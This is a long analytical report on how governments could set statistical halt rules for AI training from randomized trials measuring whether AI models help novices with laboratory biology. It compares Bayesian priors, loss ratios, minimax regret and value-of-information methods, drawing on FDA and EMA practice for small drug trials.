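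It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but they implied the ratio closest to the observed 0.79. The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was significant at the 5% level. Whoever writes a halt rule should ask forecasters about the quantity the rule uses, which here is the ratio, and decide beforehand how to combine the groups' forecasts.

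The width of the prior matters as much as its center. The width of 0.5 in the worked example is an assumption and does not come from the survey. With a width of 0.35, the chance of a doubling or more after the trial would be 32%, and with a width of 1.0 it would be 11%.

The respondents' later answers suggest that they held their first predictions loosely. After learning the result, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Compared with the 6.6% in the internet arm, that is a ratio of about 1.06. Someone who started at 2.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5 should have moved only to 1.48, and a move to 1.06 fits a standard deviation of about 1. (They may also have overreacted to a single small trial.)

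Agreement among forecasters doesn't give the width of the prior either. The middle half of the predictions for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, but the respondents had already seen one another's forecasts, and each had given a best guess. The result of a trial with 77 people per arm could easily fall outside that range by chance. It would be better to ask each forecaster for the probabilities that the ratio exceeds 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and build the prior from those answers.

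There is also a case for moving the center down, because forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies, according to research cited by Hong and colleagues. But AI forecasters have often been surprised by how fast models improve, so a correction learned from older models could be wrong for newer ones.

The survey's median respondent also put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. This increase belongs in the choice of *a*, because it concerns how much harm a given uplift does. Using it to raise the prior as well would count it twice.

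### Evidence from screen-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from non-science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the longest.

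The abstract reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it can't be used directly in a rule based on risk ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4.

The models were mostly of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, but the tasks involved no laboratory work and the result was very different. Novices with AI beat human experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. AI gave no benefit on only one task set, a long virology design problem, where people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that problem, so some of the uplift elsewhere may come from AI helping people find the right source. But the researchers had also left part of the task out of the instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence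 for any explanation.

On the log scale, the screen-based result has a standard deviation of about 0.2, which makes it roughly nine times as precise as the Active Site laboratory trial. If a rule used the screen-based result as a prior without any discount, the laboratory trial would hardly affect the outcome, and the posterior chance of a doubling or more would be 98%.

A better use of the two studies would be to estimate how screen-based results translate to the laboratory. The screen-based ratio was about 4.3 times the laboratory one, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 15. If a later model showed a sixfold uplift on the same screen-based tasks, the prior for its laboratory trial would be centered on 6/4.3, or 1.4, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 5. This prior is wide because it rests on a single pair of studies, and each new pair would make it more useful. It also assumes that the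 gap between screen-based and laboratory results stays the same as models improve.

METR (2026), a post by one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, proposes a schedule that would supply those pairs. An in-depth trial would run perhaps twice a year, and its results would help validate the faster benchmark tests that developers run on each model in between. A separate trial for each release would be hard to manage, since four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

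### Trials of older models

FDA gives Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria, as an example of borrowing from an earlier trial. Rebyota prevents repeat infections with *C. difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhea. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial, and FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

Both of those trials tested the same product. Last year's AI model is a different product from this year's, so using its trial to judge the new model is more like using adult data to judge a drug for children. FDA accepts this when the disease and the response to treatment are similar enough in adults and children, as its reviewers concluded for two diabetes drugs. It warns that unless the adult data are discounted, they would often overwhelm the data from the children's trial, whatever that trial found.

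FDA's criteria for judging the relevance of an earlier study are also useful for uplift trials. They include whether the study had similar participants, outcomes and treatment conditions, how recent it is, and whether it was randomized. FDA also prefers data on individual patients to published averages, because analysts can then adjust for differences between the studies. As a source of earlier evidence for a repeat of the same trial, the Active Site trial does well on most of these criteria, but not on treatment conditions, because the models have changed.

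A reanalysis from November 2026 gives some idea of how much that matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND went through the participants' chat transcripts and lab notebooks. They looked closely at the cloning task, in which participants first had to work out which pieces of DNA to join and how. That step needs no manual skill, so a model should be able to help with it.

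The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI arm as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who requested anything had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

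This weakens the view that a lack of hands-on skill held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several serious errors that the models in the trial made, and handle poorly written questions much better. The researchers expect that trials of newer models could find more uplift.

As a rough calculation, if all 60 people had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29, about 25 would have finished the cloning task, twice as many as did. If success on all three core tasks had risen in the same proportion, the trial's ratio would have been about 1.6 instead of 0.79. With a standard error of 0.61, the chance of a doubling or more would then be 37% instead of 6%. These assumptions are generous, because people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been worse at the laboratory work, and better advice on cloning might not help with the other tasks.

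A prior for a 2026 model should therefore be less certain than the Active Site result and have a higher center. The writers can base the size of the upward shift on how many of the old mistakes the new model still makes. FDA allows this kind of shift, called a bias parameter, when there is reliable evidence of a bias or reason to suspect one.

A bias parameter could also correct for weaknesses in the trial itself. METR notes that many participants may have been slow to learn to use AI effectively, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. If the true ratio is 25% higher than the measured ratio, the chance of at least a doubling under a flat prior rises from 6% to 12%. The rule's writers need to set the size of any such correction before the trial.

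### Measuring and limiting the prior's influence

**Effective sample size** expresses the weight of a prior as a number of trial participants. For a prior with standard deviation τ and a trial of n people with standard error s, it is approximately:

effective sample size = n × s²/τ²

The forecasters' prior counts as 153 × 0.61²/0.5², or about 230, participants in the Active Site trial. The opinions of 77 respondents would therefore carry more weight than the trial itself, which had 153 participants. The skeptical prior counts as about 465 participants, equivalent to three Active Site trials that all found no effect.

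A small pilot can count as more participants than it actually had. Suppose three of five people with AI succeeded in a pilot, compared with one of five without it. Those ten people would count as about 60 Active Site participants, because success was more common in the pilot and each person therefore provides more information about the ratio. Without a discount, this evidence would raise the chance of a doubling or more in the Active Site trial from 6% to 14%, even if the pilot had tested an older model on a different task.

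A **power prior** reduces the weight of earlier data by a fixed discount factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives each earlier participant full weight, and a factor of 0 ignores the earlier study. With normal distributions, the factor simply multiplies the precision. Applied to the screen-based study, it gives:

| Discount factor | Prior standard deviation | Effective sample size | Chance of a doubling or more after the Active Site trial |
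|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1,420 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 710 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 140 | 30% |
| 0.02 | 1.41 | 30 | 11% |
| 0 | Flat | 0 | 6% |

No formula determines which row is right. Even a factor of 0.1 gives the screen-based study almost as much weight as the laboratory trial. Writers should therefore choose an effective sample size they can defend and calculate the factor from it.

A power prior also gives the earlier study the same weight whether or not the new data agree with it. The FDA calls a clear disagreement prior-data conflict. Analysts can check for this by comparing the trial's result with the prior's prediction, allowing for noise in both. Under the forecasters' prior, a trial like Active Site's would find a ratio of 0.79 or lower about 9% of the time, which is surprising but not alarming. Under the undiscounted screen-based prior, a result that low would occur only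 about 1% of the time, a strong sign that the prior doesn't apply.

A **robust mixture prior** makes this adjustment automatically. It combines an informative component, which has weight w, with a vague component, which has weight 1 − w. After the trial, the weight of the informative component becomes:

w′ = w × f₁/(w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ measure how well each component predicted the result. Each is the height, at the observed log ratio, of a normal curve with that component's center and a variance of s² + τ². The final probability is the weighted average of the two components' posterior probabilities, with the new weights.

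One possible mixture prior gives 50% weight to the screen-based prior and the rest to a vague component centered on no effect, with a standard deviation of 1. After the Active Site result, the weight of the screen-based component falls to 12%, and the chance of a doubling or more is 16% instead of 98%. If the forecasters' prior replaces the screen-based one, its weight falls only to 39%, and the chance is 11%. The trial is too small to show clearly whether the forecasters were wrong, so the mixture can only partly correct for their prior.

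Reviewers of a mixture prior should first check that the standard deviation of its vague component is not too large. If it is 10 instead of 1, the component spreads its probability over absurdly large and small ratios and so assigns low probability to every realistic result. The weight on the forecasters' prior then rises from 50% to 84%, even though the trial result was well below their forecast.

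A simpler protection is to cap the prior's effective sample size at half the number of people in the trial. In the Active Site case, this would mean a prior standard deviation of at least 0.86. The forecasters' prior would then give a 12% chance of a doubling or more and the skeptical prior 4%, compared with 22% and 0.7% without the cap. The two priors would still lead to different decisions at a c of 10%, but neither could outweigh the trial.

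Other tasks in the same trial can also add information, as in the pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues. Their interval of 0.69 to 2.35 implies roughly a 7% chance of a doubling or more. Borrowing evidence from these tasks is easier to justify than most borrowing because the people, models and laboratory were the same, although the team chose the analysis after seeing the data.

FDA wants companies to specify the prior in the trial protocol, along with the method for finding and selecting the evidence behind it. They should explain any exclusions and show that they did not pick only favorable sources. FDA also notes that it can help to settle the borrowing method before anyone knows the results of the studies to be borrowed. For a halt rule, that would mean fixing the discount for next year's screen-based study before the study runs. Companies should also plan sensitivity analyses with other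 reasonable priors. A halt rule has to specify which prior decides the outcome, because otherwise each side could cite the analysis that favors it.

### When states hold different priors

A drug company and the FDA can negotiate a prior, and the FDA has the final say. Rival states have no regulator above them to settle the prior, and they may disagree about it in good faith. Some people took the Active Site result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how gained only through practice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak defense against misuse because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. A state whose developers are ahead also has an incentive to favor the view more skeptical of AI uplift.

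The states could agree on a single prior. If one state holds the forecasters' prior and another the skeptical one, they could adopt a mixture that gives each a weight of 50%. Before the trial, the chance of a doubling or more would be 31%. After the Active Site result, the weight on the forecasters' prior would fall to 28%, and the combined chance would be about 7%. The state whose prior predicted the result better gains influence, so neither has to concede the argument in advance. However, each state might propose a more extreme prior than it holds. A cap on effective sample size would limit this.

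The states could instead agree on a range of priors and let training continue only if every one of them gives a probability below c. With c at 10%, the Active Site data would stop training, because the forecasters' prior gives 22%. This rule protects the most worried party, but the most pessimistic prior in the range always determines the result, so the states would end up arguing about which priors to include. The rule also requires a larger trial. For a model with no effect to have a 90% chance of passing under the forecasters' prior, the trial would need about 950 people at Active Site's success rate, six times as many as took part.

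A third option is to leave priors out of the agreement and report only the **evidence ratio**, which is how many times as likely the data are under one hypothesis as under another. The Active Site result is about 2.5 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling, and each state can apply that ratio to its own prior. If those are the only two possibilities, a state that started with an 80% chance of a doubling would move to 62%, and one that started at 5% would move to 2%.

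The evidence ratio is easier for rival states to accept because neither has to adopt the other's beliefs, but it depends on which hypotheses they compare. If they compare a doubling with a 1.5-fold uplift instead of with no uplift, the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.6. Comparing "below 2" with "2 or above" would again require priors, because the states would have to say how likely each value within those ranges is.

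To reach a common decision from the ratio, the states also need to agree on a threshold for it. Suppose they let training continue only if the data favor no uplift over a doubling by at least ten to one. If the trial had nine successes in total, training could continue only if at most one was in the AI arm, and the data would favor a doubling by ten to one only if all nine were. A trial that small can hardly ever provide strong evidence in either direction.

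The agreed mixture seems the best basis for a joint halt, because it gives one answer that still depends on the data. The states should publish the evidence ratio alongside it, so that a government that rejects the prior can still use the trial. If, at the planned trial size, some honestly held priors would lead to a halt and others would not, the money would be better spent on more participants than on negotiating the prior.

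## Weighing false halts against missed triggers

Two governments that agree on a prior and a margin still need a way to choose *c*, the highest acceptable probability of excessive uplift. Whether it should be 10% or 1%, for example, depends on how bad a false halt would be compared with a missed trigger. Once the governments have judged this, they can calculate *c* by minimizing expected loss, an approach that FDA mentions for drug trials.

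Let q be the probability, after the trial, that uplift is at or above the margin. Let L_M be the loss from a missed trigger and L_F the loss from a false halt. The loss ratio R is L_M/L_F, or how many times worse a missed trigger is than a false halt.

1. Continuing to train has an expected loss of q × L_M.
2. Halting has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L_F.
3. Halting is better if q × L_M is greater than (1 − q) × L_F.
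4. Dividing both sides by L_F and rearranging gives the rule: halt if q > 1/(1 + R).

| Loss ratio R | Halt if the probability exceeds | Halt if the observed risk ratio exceeds | False halts | Missed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.17 | 25% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.97 | 54% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.81 | 82% | 0.007% |

The last three columns are approximate and describe a trial with 90% power to detect a doubling of success at the 5% level, which would take about 350 people per arm at Active Site's success rate. They also assume a 50% prior that the model has no effect and a 50% prior that it doubles success. At a ratio of 100, training stops even if the two arms do equally well.

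After the Active Site trial, the chance of a doubling or more was 22%, 6% or 0.7%, depending on the prior, so training would halt if the loss ratio R were above about 3.5, 16 or 140, respectively. People who accept the same prior only have to agree on whether R is above or below that prior's threshold, not on its exact value.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives an equivalent threshold for doctors choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. He defines each loss as the difference in outcome between the better choice and the worse one. For a halt rule, L_M therefore includes only the harm that a halt would have prevented. It excludes deaths that would happen anyway because a state outside the agreement keeps training.

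Using a single R is a simplification, because missing a tenfold uplift is worse than missing a doubling. A fuller calculation would give each size of uplift its own loss.

### The loss ratios behind the usual error rates

Drug trials conventionally allow a false-positive rate of 5% or less and a false-negative rate of 10% to 20%, according to the international guideline quoted in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015). In a superiority test of uplift with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the tolerated rate of missed triggers is 20%, four times the rate for false halts.

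The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed 80% as the conventional level of statistical power because he considered false positives about four times as serious as false negatives. Lakens (2019) quotes him as hoping that researchers would ignore the convention whenever they had grounds for another value. Cohen's weighting does not suit a halt rule, where a false negative could mean missing an AI's help with a weapon.

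The ratio of a test's error rates is not the same as the loss ratio, which also depends on the prior probability of danger. At the cutoff of a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the data are about 2.7 times as likely under the effect the trial was designed to detect as under no effect. If both start with a 50% prior, the test halts training only when the probability of danger exceeds 73%, which is right if a false halt is 2.7 times as bad as a missed trigger. If the prior for danger is 10%, the same cutoff is right if a missed trigger is 3.3 times as bad as a false halt. People who adopt these conventional error rates without stating a prior can't tell which error they have treated as worse.

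A rule-out test sets the 5% limit on missed triggers instead of false halts. Manski's complaint applies to both tests, because the theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify these particular error rates or account for how much harm each error does.

### Setting error rates by the stakes

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the error rates drug trials would use if regulators chose them by their consequences. For terminal illnesses with no existing therapies, such as pancreatic cancer, the best false-positive rate was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the standard 2.5%. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%.

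The working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015) applies the method to drug approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo define the loss from approving a useless drug as the harm from its side effects, which they set at 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. The loss from rejecting a useful drug is the severity of the disease, which they estimated from US data on deaths and disability. They assumed each drug had a 50% chance of working, then chose the trial size and cutoff that minimized the expected loss.

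| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a useful drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one (0.71/0.07). The best test therefore approves a drug with as little as about a 9% chance of working, the threshold for R = 10 in the table above. For prostate cancer, the ratio is about 0.7, and the drug needs a 58% chance of working.

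The trials for severe diseases are smaller because delay does more harm. In the model, each additional participant postpones the drug for every patient who needs it. Even so, the best trials had over 98% power for all but one of the 25 diseases, well above the usual 80% to 90%.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that the conventional trial design, with a 2.5% false-positive rate and 90% power, would be optimal for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 and 17,500 patients. That is milder than any disease on their list. The writers of a halt rule could check a draft the same way, by working out what loss ratio its error rates imply and asking whether they would defend that ratio in public.

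The method is easier to apply to uplift trials than the numbers are. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both losses from health statistics, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks or of international training halts from which to estimate R.

### Minimax regret for people who reject priors

Some people will refuse to give any probability that a model is dangerous. Manski and Tetenov accept that a Bayesian approach is compelling when someone has a credible prior, but they think many decision makers lack one. Their alternative is minimax regret. In a given state of the world, a rule's regret is the chance that it makes the wrong decision multiplied by the loss from that decision. The analyst calculates each rule's regret in every possible state and chooses the rule whose highest regret is lowest.

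*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski, 2019) gives a medical example. Patients live one year on average with the standard treatment, and a new treatment will give them either four months or five years. If the new treatment is worse, a test with the usual error rates has a 5% chance of choosing it, so the regret (the expected loss from choosing wrongly) is 0.05 × 2/3, or 1/30 of a year. If the new treatment is better, the test has a 20% chance of rejecting it, so the regret is 0.20 × 4, or 4/5 of a year. Swapping the two error rates changes these figures to 2/15 and 1/5, so maximum regret falls from 4/5 of a year to 1/5.

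The same calculation works for halt rules. The table below uses the error rates for a trial with the same size and success rate as Active Site's, in which the model either has no effect or doubles the success rate. A false halt counts as one unit of loss and a missed trigger as R units.

| Rule | False halts | Missed triggers | Maximum regret, R = 1 | Maximum regret, R = 10 | Maximum regret, R = 100 |
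|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0% | 100% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Superiority test | 2% | 71% | 0.71 | 7.1 | 71 |
| Rule-out test, margin 3 | 53% | 14% | **0.53** | 1.4 | 14 |
| Rule-out test, margin 2 | 79% | 3% | 0.79 | **0.79** | 3 |
| Always halt | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The superiority test is never the best choice here. At a ratio of 10, the rule-out test with a margin of 2 is best, but only slightly better than halting without a trial. At a ratio of 100, halting without a trial is better than using any of the tests.

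Minimax regret is less extreme than a rule that considers only the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is a missed trigger on a dangerous model, a planner following that rule will halt whatever the trial finds. Manski notes that this kind of rule commonly ignores trial data. Minimax regret uses the data because it also counts the loss from halting a harmless model.

Minimax regret still requires judgment, because someone has to choose R and decide which sizes of uplift are possible. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) shows that it may give no useful guidance on the size of a trial unless someone limits how large the effect could be. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) show that, for their version of the problem, the minimax-regret rule is the one a Bayesian would choose under the least favorable prior. A government that used the rule because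 it rejects priors would therefore be adopting that prior without having to defend it.

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, extended the method to planners who consider one error worse than the other. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of this research, reports that a one-sided test at the 5% level is the best rule for a planner who weights losses from mistaken adoption about 102 times as heavily as losses from mistaken rejection. At the 1% level, the ratio is about 970. These ratios are much larger than Cohen's four because Tetenov's method covers every possible effect size and makes the loss proportional to the effect. By the same method, a rule-out test at the 2.5% level weights losses from missed triggers about 280 times as heavily as losses from false halts.

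### What goes into each loss

A false halt delays the benefits of the next models, such as new medicines. It also gives developers outside the agreement time to catch up or take the lead, and they may be less careful than those who stopped. If a larger trial later shows that the model was harmless, governments may lose trust in the triggers and ignore the next one or leave the agreement.

The main loss from a missed trigger is the deaths in attacks that a halt would have prevented. Because the tested model already exists, most of these deaths would be in attacks that its more capable successors made possible. The loss may also be irreversible. A developer can resume training after a false halt, but once someone has stolen a model or published its weights, the developer can't withdraw it and every later attacker could use it.

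The invented threat model used earlier to derive a margin, which assumes 1,000 expected deaths a year and 50,000 deaths per successful attack, also shows how uncertain R is. Suppose a missed trigger allows training that doubles expected deaths for a year. Because some developers are outside the agreement, a halt would have prevented only half of the 1,000 extra deaths, so L_M is 500 deaths. If a false halt delays medicines that would have saved 500 lives, R is 1.

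Suppose that one successful attack in a hundred starts a pandemic that kills 500 million people. The average success then kills about 5 million people instead of 50,000, and R rises to about 100. The case for a high ratio rests largely on such rare outcomes, which can account for most of the average even though they would almost never appear in a historical record. Supporters of a high ratio can also argue that a missed trigger may bring the harms of a halt too, because governments might respond to an AI-assisted attack by stopping training for much longer than any false halt would have lasted.

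The best argument for a low ratio R is that a false halt could break up the agreement. Suppose each false halt has a 10% chance of doing so, and without the agreement the states would later miss a trigger that they would otherwise have caught. The expected loss from a false halt is then at least a tenth of the loss from a missed trigger, so R can't exceed 10, however many people an attack would kill. If the chance of a breakup is 1%, the limit is 100.

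A missed trigger can also sometimes be corrected later. The developer can add safeguards to the tested model, and a trial of its successor may catch what the first trial missed. But this depends on how soon the next trial produces results and whether anyone has stolen or published the model by then.

The breakup argument makes a ratio of 1,000 hard to defend unless the agreement could survive nearly any false alarm. A ratio near 1 is also hard to defend because it gives almost no weight to a pandemic. Values between 10 and 100 seem more reasonable, but this is a judgment that no dataset can confirm.

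Any fixed cutoff implies some combination of a prior and a loss ratio, so leaving R out of the rule only hides it. One objection to stating R is that its value is guesswork. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes a 1994 warning that the consequences of stopping a trial are so uncertain that putting values on them is "rather speculative", and that is at least as true of stopping AI development. Publishing the ratio at which the decision would change lets readers compare it with their own estimate.

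### When the loss ratio is very high

A very high R can make the trial irrelevant, partly because the trial would need so many participants. At R = 1,000, training can continue only if the probability of excessive uplift is below 0.1%. With the forecasters' prior and Active Site's success rate, a trial would need about 980 people to give a model with no effect a 90% chance of passing at R = 10. It would need about 1,750 at R = 100 and 2,500 at R = 1,000. The last figure is sixteen times the number who took part in Active Site's trial.

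A determined group of states could perhaps pay for that, but adding participants can't fix a trial that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and 5% of dangerous models would show no uplift however many people took part, perhaps because participants use the model badly or the trial leaves out the step where it helps most. If an enormous trial finds no uplift, the probability of danger is still 0.025/(0.025 + 0.5), or 4.8%. If R is above 20, training halts whatever the trial finds. If only 1% of dangerous models would go undetected, that limit rises to 100.

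In general, a trial can't clear a model if R is greater than (1 − q₀)/(q₀ × e), where q₀ is the probability of danger before the trial and e is the share of dangerous models that the trial can't detect. People disagree about e. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's more optimistic view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe with respect to that risk, which implies a small e.

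Anyone whose R is above this limit should argue for a halt directly, because running the trial would imply that its result could affect the decision. Alternatively, they could lower e by using a more realistic task, more skilled participants and better training in using the model.

### When a trial is worth running

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* notes that information has value only if it changes the decision. The **expected value of perfect information** is how much expected loss would fall if the decision maker learned the truth before deciding. If there are two possible decisions and the loss from a false halt is counted as 1, it equals the smaller of q₀ × R and 1 − q₀.

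For R = 10, perfect information is worth 0.5 units if the probability of danger is 50%, and 0.1 units if it is 1%. Its value peaks at 0.91 units when the probability is at the threshold of 9.1%, where halting and continuing have the same expected loss. If a false halt would cost $10 billion, a trial of a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous could be worth at most $1 billion.

A real trial is worth less than a perfect one because it can be wrong. Its value is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss of the best decision. The table gives this value in units of the loss from one false halt, before subtracting the trial's cost. As before, the model has a 50% chance of having no effect and a 50% chance of doubling success.

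| Loss ratio R | Value of a trial like Active Site's (153 people) | Value of a trial with about 700 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 100 | Under 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.001 | 0.06 |

If a missed trigger is treated as 10 times as bad as a false halt, the larger trial is worth about 25 times as much as the small one, with between four and five times as many participants. The small trial is worth less because it almost always leads to a halt, which the decision maker would have chosen without it. If 5% of dangerous models would go undetected, even the larger trial is worth nothing at ratios of 100 and 1,000.

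These values also hold only if the result arrives immediately. If a false halt would last two years and training stops during a six-month trial, the trial can prevent at most eighteen months of the halt, so it loses about a quarter of its value. If training continues during the trial, the model's successors may be finished before the result arrives. Chemical safety researchers face a similar problem, and *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* counts the duration of toxicity tests as well as their cost.

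Epanomeritakis and Viviano offer a version for people without a prior. Their "A-value" is the highest cost at which another study is still worth running, calculated from the first study's estimate and standard error. By their calculation, waiting for the conventional cutoff of 1.96 standard errors makes sense only if an equally precise second study costs very little, about 0.15% of the first study's standard error, with both measured in units of welfare. They leave out benefits lost while waiting, which they consider reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. That assumption is doubtful for AI models, which stay current only briefly.

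## Learning from how drug regulators decide on small trials

Drug regulators often have to decide on as little evidence as Active Site's nine successes. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that damages the heart muscle and slows growth. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have it, so nobody can run a trial with several hundred patients. Regulators have written rules for such cases, and many of their decisions have since been tested against better evidence.

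### One trial or two

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works before FDA can approve it. According to FDA's revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), this evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and must allow qualified experts to conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. FDA traditionally relied on two trials. Since 1997, it has also been able to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, meaning other findings that support the result. The legal requirements are the same for rare and common diseases, according to the National Academies' *Regulatory Processes for Rare Disease Drugs* (2024).

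FDA describes two usual ways for a single trial to be enough:

- Strong confirmatory evidence backs up an ordinary trial. This generally means trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of similar drugs.
- The trial is so persuasive that early-phase studies can provide the rest. Such a trial measures something like death or irreversible harm, has ample power and little missing data, and finds consistent benefits across other outcomes and groups of patients.

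FDA may also demand a stricter significance level than the usual one-sided 2.5% if there was little reason to expect the drug to work. When trials have 90% power at the 2.5% level, about 3% of positive results are false if half of the tested drugs work, but about 35% are false if only one in twenty works.

In February 2026, two FDA leaders announced that the agency would by default require one pivotal trial for drug approval (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). They accept that a second trial cuts the chance of a false positive for an inert drug from 250 to 6 in 10,000, but argue that modern biology now provides much of that reassurance. They also argue that two trials can both mislead if they have a poor control group or a dubious endpoint. FDA may still require a second trial if a drug's mechanism is vague, if the outcome is short-term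 or a substitute for the one that matters, or if the first trial has some other weakness.

Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior officials were concerned about how FDA developed and announced the single-trial policy. The change in practice may be smaller than it sounds. Robert Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that FDA had most often approved new drugs on the basis of one study since 2017.

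An uplift trial is a candidate for a second study under Prasad and Makary's criteria, because its outcome is short-term and stands in for a real attempt, and because nobody can trace how a model helps a novice the way a pharmacologist can trace how a drug acts on its target.

### Diseases with very few patients

The *Guideline on Clinical Trials in Small Populations* (2006) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) took effect in 2007, and EMA still lists the first version as current. EMA judges drugs for rare diseases by the same standards as other drugs but takes recruitment limits into account. It ranks evidence from the combined results of randomized trials at the top to expert opinion at the bottom, and says that regulators should ignore none of it. A controlled trial with low statistical power may be better than no controlled trial. A company that departs from the usual methods has to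 justify this in the trial protocol, and the rarity of the disease is not enough by itself.

EMA also recommends measuring outcomes on a continuous scale, because sorting patients into successes and failures discards information. If novices' laboratory performance follows a bell curve and an AI model shifts the whole curve slightly upward, a pass mark that half the participants reach keeps about 64% of the information in their scores. A pass mark that only 6.6% reach, the rate in Active Site's internet arm, keeps about 27%, so the trial needs nearly four times as many people to detect the same shift as it would using the full scores. A halt rule could use a graded score instead, but its writers would have to convert the margin from success rates into points.

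Some of EMA's flexibility would be dangerous in a halt rule. EMA accepts that when nobody knows which endpoint is best, naming one in advance may be too conservative, and a company may learn more by collecting and reporting all sensible endpoints. In an uplift trial, this would let people choose the endpoint that gives the decision they want.

FDA announced its own process for very rare diseases on September 3, 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary and Center Directors Tidmarsh and Prasad Announce 2 New Programs* (2025). FDA's *CDER/CBER Rare Disease Evidence Principles (RDEP)* covers drugs that correct a known genetic defect, generally for diseases with fewer than 1,000 US patients. The disease must lead quickly to serious disability or death and have no adequate alternative treatment. One trial can be enough, even without a control group, if strong confirmatory evidence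 supports it. The company must apply before its main trial starts, then meets with FDA to settle which data will count.

In February 2026, FDA proposed a similar approach for treatments tailored to individual patients, in *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. The law firm AGG explains in *New Frontier* that when a randomized trial isn't feasible, approval may rest on evidence about the biology of the disease, signs that the treatment reached its target, and comparisons with untreated patients. McDermott, another law firm, notes in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* that this is not a new approval pathway and that the legal standard still applies.

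A trial without a control group can work for these diseases because doctors know what happens to untreated patients. The same reasoning could apply to a task that novices almost never complete without AI. Suppose the success rate without AI was 1% in earlier trials, and 5 of 20 novices succeeded with a new model. If the model made no difference, five or more successes would occur in fewer than two in a million such trials. FDA's conditions for outside comparison groups would still matter, including similar participants, an objective endpoint and an effect too large for bias to explain. A high success count in this kind of trial could justify a quick halt, but a low count among 20 people would be poor evidence that the model is safe.

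### Accelerated approval and its record

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug before it knows whether the drug helps patients live longer or better. The FDA bases the decision on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a traditional one if that trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails or never takes place.

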